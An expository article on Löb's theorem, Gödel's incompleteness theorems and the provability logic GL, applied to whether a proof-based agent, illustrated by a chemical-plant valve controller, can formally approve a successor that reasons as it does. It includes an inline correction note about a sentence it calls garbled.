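# Mechanically checking an agent's reasoning about itself

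## Formal proof, provability and Löb's theorem

A program that plans ahead, builds other programs or rewrites its own code has to reason about what it will later do. This includes predicting what it, or whatever replaces it, will conclude. When those conclusions come from formal proofs, the predictions are mathematical statements, and a machine can check many of them. Logicians have studied such statements since Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in 1930, and they know the limits of this checking fairly precisely.

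Suppose a program runs the valves in a chemical plant and opens a valve only after finding a formal proof that no tank will overflow as a result. Its computer is due for replacement, so the program has to decide whether to hand control to an exact copy of itself on a new machine. The copy has the same axioms and follows the same rule, but the program still needs a proof that handing over control is safe. The obvious proof is that the copy opens a valve only if it has proved that doing so is safe, and whatever the copy proves is true, so every valve it opens is safe to open. Because the copy reasons exactly as the program does, the second premise amounts to a claim that the program's own method of reasoning never goes wrong. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how little of that claim the program can prove.

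*Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats agents as parts of the world they act in, credits the problem of an agent trusting its future selves to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013). In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the agent acts only if it can prove that the act will achieve its goal, and it wants general permission to delegate to a second agent. A machine considering changes to its own source code faces the same issue. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a chain of agents, each building the next, and explains that the successor's logic matters because a successor that reasons in a contradictory theory can prove that any action achieves the goal. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that this approach faced "serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem".

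### Theories and proofs

A theory T is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference. A program must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows by a rule. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and "T proves φ" (written T ⊢ φ) means only that some such list ends in φ. The standard example of a theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, as well as induction: if a property holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, then it holds of every number. PA has infinitely many axioms because it needs a separate induction axiom for each formula, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that recognising one is a mechanical task.

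A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, which makes it useless. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods, as an example below shows. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

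"Complete" also has another meaning. *Gödel, Kurt (1906–78)* (Dawson, 1998) lists both the completeness of first-order logic and the incompleteness of formalized arithmetic among Gödel's fundamental theorems, and the two don't conflict. First-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", is complete in the sense that a sentence has a proof from given axioms whenever it is true in every structure that satisfies those axioms. Many different structures satisfy the axioms of PA, and some sentences are true in some of these structures and false in others, so PA proves neither those sentences nor their negations.

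### Checking, searching and model checking

People use "the computer verified it" for at least three different jobs.

| Job | What goes in | Does it halt? | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | A theory and a text offered as a proof | Always | Yes: the text is a proof in that theory. No: this text is not one, though another may be. |
| Proof search | A theory and a sentence | Certainly if a proof exists and the search is exhaustive; otherwise perhaps never | A proof, if one turns up. Silence so far means nothing. |
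| Model checking | A finite model and a formula | Always | The formula is true, or false, in that model. |

A model here is a set of states with links between them, plus a record of which basic facts hold in which state. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2021), in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, define truth at a state by working down through the formula. "p and q" is true at a state if both p and q are true there, and "p holds at every next state" is true if p is true at every state to which a link leads. On a finite model a program can simply follow this definition, since it has finitely many states and finitely many parts of the formula to visit. For the chemical plant, a model might have one state for each combination of valve positions and tank levels, and the checker could establish that no permitted move from a half-full tank leads to an overflow. That result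 is about the model. If the engineers left a leaking pipe out of it, the checker will not find the leak. (Proofs have the same weakness, with axioms in place of the model.)

Whether a search for proofs can be turned into a reliable yes-or-no procedure depends on the theory. A set of sentences is decidable if some program always halts and correctly reports whether a given sentence is in the set. The theorems of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, form a decidable set. A set is semi-decidable if some program can list its members one by one, so that every member eventually appears, but a user checking a non-member may wait forever. The theorems of PA form a set that is semi-decidable but not decidable. A program can list them by going through all finite texts in order of length, checking each one as a proof, and printing the last line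 of each that passes. If PA were complete, the set would be decidable, because a program could search for a proof of φ and a proof of ¬φ side by side and would eventually find one of them.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA is about numbers. To use it to reason about proofs, Gödel coded texts as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" gets the number 1 and the symbol "=" gets the number 2. The formula 0=0 then has the symbol numbers 1, 2, 1, and one way to pack them into a single number is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method packs the codes of its lines into one number. Other codings work just as well, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

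After this step, "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is a relation between numbers, just as "x divides y" is. We write it Prf(x, y). Since a program can check proofs, the relation is decidable, and even weak theories of arithmetic prove each true instance of it and refute each false one. The provability predicate is "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". Applying it to ⌜φ⌝, the code number of φ, gives a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, that is true exactly when T proves φ.

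If φ has a proof with code n, then T can prove Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation and conclude □φ. If φ has no proof, T can refute Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) for each particular number n, but it may still be unable to prove that no number codes a proof of φ.

The middle step in the valve program's argument, "whatever it proves is true", now has an exact form. It would be convenient to write it as one sentence, but Tarski's theorem on truth rules that out: no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. What remains is a list with one entry for every sentence φ:

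□φ → φ

This is the reflection schema. Let ⊥ be a falsehood such as 0=1. Since T refutes ⊥, the instance □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "T does not prove a contradiction", which is the consistency statement Con.

### The derivability conditions

Löb's proof needs only three facts about □, which hold for PA and for a great many other theories.

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
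- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the calculation just described: given a proof, T can confirm that it is one. D2 holds because anyone with a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ can put them end to end and add χ as a last line, and T can verify that this always works. D3 is D1 over again, but carried out inside T, and it takes the most labour to establish because the whole argument for D1 has to be turned into a proof in T. (Numbering varies. The entry on incompleteness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has D2 and D3 the other way round.)

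D1 is a rule about theorems, and it is easy to misuse. If φ has a proof, then so does □φ, but the implication φ → □φ ("if φ is true then T proves it") does not follow from this rule and fails for some sentences. *Löb's Lemma*, an online exposition of Löb's theorem, shows how the mistake happens. Someone assumes P for the sake of argument, applies D1 to P as though it were a theorem, and concludes P → □P.

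### The diagonal lemma

The remaining ingredient is a way to build sentences that refer to their own code numbers. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* proves it by substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code m and writing the number n in place of its variable. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of sub(x, x)", and let k be its code. Let D be B(k), the result of writing B's own code into B. Then D is the claim that A holds of sub(k, k). Writing k into the formula with code k gives B(k), so sub(k, k) is the code of D. T can prove this by calculation, and the equivalence follows.

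The lemma establishes only that D and A(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, that is, either both true or both false. People often gloss D as "I have property A", which is easier to remember, but the proofs below use only the equivalence.

If A(x) is "x is not the code of a theorem", we get Gödel's sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. Then ¬□G is true, and so is G, by the equivalence. Since G is true but has no proof in T, G → □G is false.

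To show that PA's theorems are undecidable, suppose some program decides them. Since the set of theorems is then decidable, there is a formula Thm(x) that T proves for the code of every theorem and refutes for every other code. The lemma gives a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ ¬Thm(⌜H⌝). If T proves H, it proves both Thm(⌜H⌝) and its negation. If T does not prove H, it proves ¬Thm(⌜H⌝), and therefore H. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists. The argument works for every consistent theory that contains a small core of arithmetic, and adding axioms does not make the theorems decidable as long as a program can still recognise the axioms.

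### Löb's theorem

Let B be a sentence that T proves is equivalent to its own provability (T ⊢ B ↔ □B), the opposite of Gödel's sentence. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves B. Löb answered the question by proving a more general result.

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a theorem, then φ" produces a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. T then proves each of the following lines.

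1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 3.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
8. □ψ → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □ψ → φ, from line 8 and the supposition □φ → φ.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, by D1 from line 10.
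12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The proof first uses the supposition at line 9. The earlier lines hold for any φ and show that if ψ has a proof, so does φ. The supposition then lets us infer "φ is true" from "φ has a proof", which gives "if ψ has a proof, φ is true". This is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ, and φ follows. D1 may be applied only to sentences that T has already proved, as it is at lines 3 and 11.

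The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves ψ → φ for any ψ. So T proves exactly those instances of the reflection schema in which φ is already a theorem, which are the instances where reflection isn't needed. The answer to Henkin's question is yes, because if T ⊢ B ↔ □B, then T ⊢ □B → B, and hence T ⊢ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* records that T also proves a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

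### Gödel's second theorem

By Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥, if T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con, and T ⊢ ⊥ means that T is inconsistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. The contrapositive is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T does not prove Con.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that T does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. That consistency is equivalent to ¬□φ, and T proves the equivalence, so T + ¬φ does not prove ¬□φ. It follows that T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, or its contrapositive □φ → φ. Hence T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ, which is Löb's theorem.

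The second theorem also provides the example promised earlier of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Take a consistent T and add the false axiom □⊥. The result is consistent, since otherwise T would prove ¬□⊥, which the second theorem rules out. It is unsound because one of its theorems is that T proves a contradiction. Any structure that satisfies these axioms must contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and one of these extras satisfies the definition of a code for a proof of ⊥, although no actual text corresponds to it. This gives an intuition for why T cannot prove reflection in general. Within T, □φ means only that something satisfies Prf, and T's axioms cannot guarantee that it decodes into a real proof.

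*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "This is a good intuition for why reflection is out of reach: □φ assures T only that something satisfies Prf, and T's axioms cannot guarantee that this something decodes into a real proof."*

The exact definition of □ matters too. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser defined an alternative predicate that holds of φ when φ has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T proves that it does not hold of ⊥. T has a proof of ¬⊥ with some code n, and a calculation in T shows that no number up to n codes a proof of ⊥. The definition excludes any proof of ⊥ with a code larger than n, because the proof of ¬⊥ has a smaller one. By Löb's argument, Rosser's predicate must therefore violate D2 or D3. It is of little help to an agent, because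 its definition excludes the proofs of ⊥ that a consistency proof is supposed to show don't exist.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems apply only to theories that can describe their own proofs. Presburger arithmetic can't, so they don't apply to it. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026), whose proofs a computer has checked line by line, states the second theorem for consistent theories that include basic arithmetic and induction for formulas of the form "there is a number such that...", where a bounded calculation can test the rest. This requirement is much weaker than PA, so the theorem still applies if the arithmetic is weakened a little.

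The theorems limit what T can prove about itself, but not what another theory can prove about T. They therefore don't imply that nobody can ever know whether T is consistent, which is the usual misreading. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using a form of induction that extends further than PA's own. The theorems also give no reason to doubt T. Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, and PA's failure to prove this is no evidence against it. A proof of Con inside T would be poor evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

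Suppose the valve program does its arithmetic in PA. Engineers can prove in set theory that PA is sound, and if they also trust the axioms that describe the tanks and valves, they have good reason to approve the copy. The program cannot reproduce their argument as long as its rule accepts only proofs in its own theory. If it could also use set theory, it could approve a copy that reasons in PA, but a copy that reasons in set theory would raise the same question.

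## Writing down what an agent claims about its own future

Before a machine can check the claim "what I do later will be safe", someone has to write it in a formal language. The claim can be written in several ways that sound much alike in English. A machine can prove some of these versions with ordinary effort, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving others.

### An agent that builds agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the standard model in 2013. An agent has a goal and a range of possible acts, including building another agent. It takes an act only if T proves that the act will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each approves building another much like itself, which can do the same in turn.

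We can picture such an agent as two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an act along with a purported proof that the act is safe. The verifier checks the proof and blocks the act if the check fails. The suggester doesn't have to be reliable, because no proposal gets past the verifier without a valid proof.

T needs vocabulary for acts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds relation symbols to the language of arithmetic and assumes that the resulting language can express "the first agent takes its nth action". For the valve program from the previous section, let does(b) mean "the successor carries out act b" and let safe(b) mean "carrying out b makes no tank overflow". An act here includes its circumstances, so opening a valve into a full tank and opening the same valve into an empty one are different acts.

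People can disagree about what "safe" should mean. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who held that the word has meaning only relative to the values of a system's users and beneficiaries. Creighton adds that technical work can mostly leave this question aside. The derivation below can do so because it is valid whatever sentence replaces safe(b).

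The successor may be a copy on a new machine, an improved version, or simply the same program tomorrow. In the last case, the agent faces the problem even if it builds nothing, because the results of leaving itself running depend on proofs it hasn't found yet. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a short online essay, presents this as a puzzle: an agent that cannot trust its own reasoning has no obvious reason to think its continued existence is valuable.

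### Where the proof breaks

The valve program is considering a successor that reasons in T and follows the same rule. To approve it, the program needs a proof in T, for every act b open to the successor, that if the successor does b, then b is safe. The program's obvious argument for its copy has three lines when written in symbols.

1. does(b) → □safe(b)
2. □safe(b) → safe(b)
3. does(b) → safe(b)

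Line 1 holds because the successor's verifier accepts nothing without a proof. T can prove this from the successor's code, just as an engineer can show that a program never reaches a certain instruction without passing a certain test. Line 2 is the trust premise, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2.

Line 2 is an instance of the reflection schema, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves safe(b). Suppose b is opening the inlet valve of a tank that is already full. The tank will overflow, so safe(b) is false. If T proved line 2 for this b, it would also prove safe(b), and the valve program's rule would then allow it to flood the plant. So if T proves only true statements about tanks, it cannot prove line 2 for this act, and the argument for approving the successor fails.

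Frustratingly, line 2 is true. T has no proof that filling a full tank is safe, so "if T proves it, then it is so" holds trivially, and the successor will never open that valve. The program may even have a proof that opening the valve is unsafe, but this doesn't help. Given T ⊢ ¬safe(b), a proof of safe(b) would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent T would prove everything, including safe(b). T can prove both of these facts, so for this act line 2 is equivalent to Con, and the program would have to prove that its own theory is consistent just to rule out one plainly disastrous act.

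The program can leave out harmful acts only if it knows which acts they are, and people want a successor that reasons because it will come up with acts that nobody has examined yet. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions of an agent, even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent doing the reasoning. An agent that could list and vet all of its successor's acts in advance would have little use for the successor. Line 2 follows immediately for acts already proved safe, but approval also has to cover acts that the agent has not seen, and safe(b) will be false or unprovable for some of those.

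The derivation rules out one route to line 3 but doesn't show that line 3 has no proof. Whether another route exists depends on the successor. Suppose the successor searches through all proofs and carries out every act it finds a proof for. Then T proves that does(b) and □safe(b) are equivalent, so line 3 is equivalent to line 2, and Löb's theorem blocks every route to it. If something besides the proof rule restrains the successor, line 3 may be provable from that restraint. The Löbian obstacle therefore concerns approving a successor on the basis of its proof rule alone.

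*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a condition on a chain of agents: each can prove the next one's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker, so the theories must get weaker at each step. The book uses "weaker" to mean that the later theory proves only some of what the earlier one proves. This is a little too strict, because Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent can be carried out in a theory that doesn't prove everything PA does. But no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency, or that of a theory that contains it, so an agent using such a theory can't prove the theory of an exact copy consistent.

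### Four sentences that sound alike

"The successor's reasoning is safe" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What T has to prove | Does Löb's theorem block it? | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every theorem of T is true | □φ → φ, for every φ | Yes, except where T already proves φ | Whether the successor reasons in T, or acts on what it proves |
| Every act the successor can take is safe, as its code shows | does(b) → safe(b), for every b, by an argument that doesn't mention proofs | No | Whether the successor reasons well or achieves anything |
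| This particular act is safe, and here is the proof | safe(b), for one b | No | Everything about other acts |
| The successor runs a correct proof checker | If the checker accepts a text as a proof of φ, the text is a proof of φ in T | No | Whether what T proves is true |

The claim that every theorem is true covers far more than the valve program needs, including every theorem about prime numbers. Restricting the claim to sentences about valves, as line 2 does, makes no difference, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately.

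A proof from the code can succeed where the successor has some physical or programmed limit. Suppose the engineers add a limiter that shuts every inlet valve once its tank is nine-tenths full, whatever the rest of the program has concluded. T can then prove by induction that no tank overflows, because the levels start below the brim and no single step carries them past it. This proof would hold even if the successor reasoned in a contradictory theory. However, the limiter would also stop the successor from running a tank at 95 per cent, even if it discovered a provably safe way to do so. If the engineers remove the limiter, only the proof rule restricts when the successor can open a valve, and an argument from the code has to rely on line 2 again.

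An agent needs reflection when it knows only that a proof exists, not when it has the proof itself. If the successor sends its proof of safe(b), the valve program can check it and then has its own proof of safe(b). But suppose the program finds an automated theorem prover elsewhere in the plant, establishes that it works correctly in T, and reads a useful lemma φ off its screen. The program can then conclude only □φ, and getting from there to φ takes the same step as line 2. It could search for the proof itself and would eventually find it, but then the prover would have saved it no work.

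One remedy in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent then has to trust only the assistant's conclusions, a problem the paper has already built a special system to handle. If the assistant provides complete proofs, the first agent doesn't need the special system, but it has to stay switched on to check each proof, which a valve program can't do if its computer will soon be gone.

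The claim about the checker can be proved by ordinary program verification. Checking a proof takes a finite series of comparisons, and PA can prove that a well-written checker does them correctly. This establishes only line 1, because a correct checker for an inconsistent theory will accept a valid proof that it is safe to fill a full tank.

An agent's designers might hope to get round all this by changing the condition for acting. Instead of requiring a proof that b is safe, they could require a proof that b is acceptable, where an act is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence:

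T ⊢ ok(b) ↔ (safe(b) ∨ □ok(b)).

The agent can now trust its successor's proofs, because □ok(b) → ok(b) follows directly from the definition. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves ok(b) for every b, including the full tank, so the new condition permits everything. The definition was supposed to lead back, through any number of proofs about proofs, to an act that is actually safe, but nothing in it guarantees this.

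### Can the trust stay unstated?

Some critics accept this mathematics but deny that it matters. They argue that any agent that acts on proofs already relies on their being true, though no agent has ever proved that they are. A chess program, for example, has no axiom stating that its rules are the real rules of chess. Whether a theory is sound depends on how its symbols map onto the world, and that mapping lies outside the theory. The agent's trust in its logic must therefore be a belief held outside that logic. Once it has this belief, it should trust any valid proof, no matter who produced it. On this view, Löb's theorem is a roundabout way to rediscover David Hume's problem of induction, the observation that logic alone cannot justify expecting our reasoning to fit the world.

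One reply is to write the belief down and see what follows. If the belief is "T is sound", adding it to T gives a stronger theory T′. Like the valve program with set theory, the agent can then approve agents that use T, but not an agent like itself. If the belief is "T, together with this very belief, is sound", the resulting theory proves its own reflection schema, so by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

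Replacing "T proves" with "the agent believes" doesn't help either if belief obeys the usual rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines formal logics of knowledge and belief, which typically assume that an agent believes every theorem of the logic, that it believes the consequences of its beliefs, and that when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. These assumptions are D1, D2 and D3 with "believes" in place of □. If the language also contains sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows. Logics of knowledge add the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which by Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable. Logics of belief often use a weaker axiom, that the agent never believes a contradiction. This can be written "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥", so by Löb's theorem these logics prove ⊥ as well.

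The paper finds the inconsistency in several standard systems, including S4, S5 and KD45, and proposes two replacements. It concludes that most existing models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents. That conclusion depends on the self-referring sentences. Without them, the standard logics are consistent, so the problem doesn't affect someone who uses them to analyse a card game.

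These results don't apply to a belief that is never written down, but it is hard to see how such a belief would help. The agent in the model builds a successor only if it has a proof that doing so is safe, and an unstated belief provides no proof. Either the belief changes how the agent decides, in which case someone needs to specify the new decision rule, or the agent still refuses to build its copy. Defenders of the proposal have suggested that both agents could hold the larger theory T′ but accept only proofs in T. If the decision to delegate also needs a proof in T, the original obstacle returns. If the first agent may use T′ for that decision and the second may not, the second is weaker and cannot delegate to a third.

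Part of the disagreement is about the word "trust". Defenders of the unstated belief say that a definition of trust must be wrong if it allows an agent to fail to trust itself. Their opponents define trust as a willingness to hand over an important task, and they take the failure as a sign that the agent is badly designed. The theorem and the agent's behaviour in the model are the same under either definition.

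The proposal works better as a suggested new rule. Suppose the designers, who have their own reasons to trust T, let the valve program act only if T proves the act safe, or if the act is building a machine that T proves will follow this same rule. If T is sound, no machine in the resulting line will open a valve unsafely. The program can't prove this, but the designers can, and that may be all they need to keep tanks from overflowing. However, the rule only lets the program build machines that follow it exactly. If someone proposes a better rule, the program has no basis for judging it.

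A rule like this is also dangerous when the goal is to get something done. Suppose a pipe needs flushing once, on any day, and the program may either flush it or hand the job to a successor under the same rule. Handing over is always permitted, so every agent in the line can do it and leave the pipe dirty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a similar failure, the procrastination paradox, in which incorrect reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. They show that in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches run either into this paradox or into the Löbian obstacle. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described the obstacle in its announcement of the paper as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites", so an agent designer has to avoid too little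 trust as well as too much.

### Trusting predecessors instead

We have reason to expect some limit on trust between equals. Suppose the past is infinite and a mathematician accepts a theorem because her adviser vouched for it. Her adviser accepted it from his own adviser, and so on back without end. Each checked carefully that the previous one used sound methods and stated only proven results. Yet nobody ever proved the theorem, and it could be false. If we could accept a statement in one theory merely because it had been accepted in an equally strong theory, nothing would rule out a chain like this.

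One proposed solution is to give the line of reasoners a beginning. The first reasoner works in T₀ and proves everything from the axioms. The second works in T₁, which is T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". The third works in T₂, which extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. All of these theories are sound if T₀ is, and any chain of borrowed results eventually ends at a reasoner that proved the result itself. This lets an agent with limited memory rely on a lemma it proved earlier, even if it has discarded the proof.

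However, this arrangement only lets a later agent vouch for an earlier one, and building successors requires the reverse. On Friday the agent reasons in T₀ and has to decide whether to let Saturday's agent take over with T₁. Since T₁ contains T₀, a proof in T₀ that T₁ is consistent would also prove T₀ consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Proponents of the arrangement sometimes add that this difficulty comes from the proof-based framework and doesn't apply to computing agents in general. They are right that nothing prevents engineers from building the whole sequence of machines, but the engineers would have to approve each successor themselves, since no machine in the sequence could prove that the next one is safe.

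### Agents that don't act on proofs

Most programs don't look for a proof before they act, and a hardware fault might, very rarely, cause a real verifier to accept an invalid proof. A result about perfect deduction may therefore not apply to real systems.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contrasts proof-based agents with utility-maximising agents, which calculate how good each act's results are likely to be and choose the best act. It grants that proofs might show that an agent's actions meet certain conditions, including ethical ones. But it notes that a proof-based agent must still assume a prior distribution over environments (starting probabilities for what its world might be like), so its proofs are only as good as that assumption. A contributor to the forum discussion *seeking collaborators* also prefers probabilities, and reports losing interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because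 results about probabilistic agents look strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

People who study the deductive case reply that deduction is much better understood than reasoning with probabilities about logical facts. They also expect an agent that examines another agent's source code to use deduction to work out what the code does, even if it needs probabilities to judge whether the hardware will run the code correctly. Nor do probabilities by themselves remove self-reference. Suppose an agent considers the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it a probability that low and knows that it does, it knows that the sentence is true and should have given it a high probability. It would take a separate proof to show that a probabilistic form of trust can avoid such problems.

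The objection does narrow the obstacle. An agent that never demands a proof will not refuse to build a successor because it lacks one, and it may delegate successfully based on evidence and past performance. But it has no proof that its successor is safe. Löb's theorem constrains anyone who wants a proof that covers acts nobody has examined yet, when the successor's own proofs are the only safeguard against a harmful act.

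## Deciding propositional statements about provability

The argument for approving the valve program's copy depended only on how "if", "not" and "is provable" fitted together, not on the content of safe(b). A program can settle every question of this kind. Given a statement built from letters p, q and so on with the usual connectives and □, it always halts and determines whether PA proves the statement for every choice of sentences in place of the letters. PA as a whole is undecidable, but these statements are only a small part of what it can express.

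### The logic GL

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is a logic for exactly these statements. Its axioms are all formulas of the following three forms:

- propositional tautologies, such as A → A, including those with boxes inside, such as □p → □p;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, known as Löb's axiom.

It has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. The second axiom is D2 and the second rule is D1. Löb's axiom is the version of Löb's theorem that T proves about itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared in this form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, not on arithmetic.

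D3 is missing from the axioms because GL can derive it. Let B be A ∧ □A. If A is true, then □B → B is true, since □B implies □A. GL proves this, so it also proves □A → □(□B → B). Löb's axiom then gives □B, which implies □□A.

GL also has models, which make it easy to check by machine. A model of GL is a finite set of worlds with links between them and a record of which letters are true at each world. The links must be transitive (if w links to v and v links to u, then w links to u), and no world may link to itself. These conditions rule out loops, so every path of links ends. We say v is above w if w links to v.

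Connectives work as usual at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world above it. An end world has no worlds above it, so □A is true there for every A, even ⊥. This resembles the theory from the first section that is consistent but has □⊥ as an axiom. The rank of a world is the length of the longest path upward from it, so end worlds have rank 0, and □⊥ is true only there.

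Löb's axiom is true at every world of every such model. Suppose □p is false at w. Then p is false at some world above w. Let v be such a world of lowest rank. Any world above v is also above w and has a lower rank than v, so p is true there. Hence □p is true at v while p is false, which makes □p → p false at v and □(□p → p) false at w. So wherever □(□p → p) is true, □p is true too.

In 1971 Krister Segerberg showed that GL proves every valid formula, meaning every formula that is true at all worlds of all these models. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the same result independently. This result already gives a crude decision procedure, because a program can list GL's proofs and the finite models in parallel until it finds either a proof of the formula or a world where the formula is false.

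### What GL's verdicts mean for PA

A realization assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each propositional letter, keeps the connectives, and translates □ as PA's provability predicate. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves its translation under every realization.

**Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves every realization of A.

If GL proves A, then PA proves every realization of A, because PA satisfies D1 and D2 and proves the formalised version of Löb's theorem, so any GL proof translates line by line into PA proofs. Conversely, suppose GL doesn't prove A. By Segerberg's result, A is false at some world of a finite model. Solovay showed how to imitate that model with self-referential sentences of arithmetic, which gives a realization of A that PA doesn't prove. Saitou and Noguchi's computer-checked work includes a Lean proof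 of this theorem.

A positive answer from GL therefore covers every realization of the formula, while a negative answer means only that PA fails to prove at least one. For example, GL doesn't prove □p → p, but PA does prove the instance where p is 0=0. Arbital's page on provability logic adds that there is a single realization under which PA proves none of the formulas that GL doesn't prove. PA may still prove some of those formulas under a realization chosen for other reasons, such as one in which p is a sentence about a particular valve.

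A negative answer also doesn't mean that the formula is false, because GL only determines what PA can prove. For example, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, which is true, but GL doesn't prove the formula because it is false at every end world.

For a theory T other than PA, positive answers hold whenever T satisfies D1 to D3, but negative answers require more. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) states that T must include a modest amount of induction, and that whenever T proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, there must really be one. PA with the false axiom □⊥ added fails the second requirement. It proves its own inconsistency, even though □⊥ is not a theorem of GL.

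### Running the check

Listing proofs and models works in principle but could take impractically long. A tableau procedure instead attempts to build a countermodel, which is a model with a world where the formula is false. If every attempt fails, the formula is valid.

The procedure keeps a list of formulas that must be true at the world under construction. To test A, it starts with a single world whose list contains only ¬A, and then applies these rules:

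1. If a list contains ⊥, or both B and ¬B for some formula B, close it. No such world can exist.
2. Break up connectives. If ¬(B → C) is on the list, add B and ¬C. If B → C is on it, split the attempt in two, adding ¬B in one branch and C in the other. Treat "and", "or" and double negation in the same way.
3. When nothing is left to break up, look for an entry of the form ¬□B. It requires a world above this one where B is false. Start a list for that world with ¬B and □B. For every □C on the old list, add both C and □C to the new one.

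Only the third rule is specific to GL. The entry ¬B is there because □B is false at the old world. C and □C are there because whatever holds at all worlds above the old one also holds at the new world and at all worlds above that. The entry □B comes from the reasoning about Löb's axiom. If B is false at some world above the old one, we can choose such a world with the lowest possible rank, and □B is true there. *Automated Proof Search in Gödel-Löb Provability Logic* gives the rule in this form, as part of Goré and Kelly's tableau system.

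If rule 2 splits an attempt, the procedure can rule out that world only after both branches close. But if a list contains several entries of the form ¬□B, each needs its own new world, so the attempt fails as soon as one of those worlds proves impossible.

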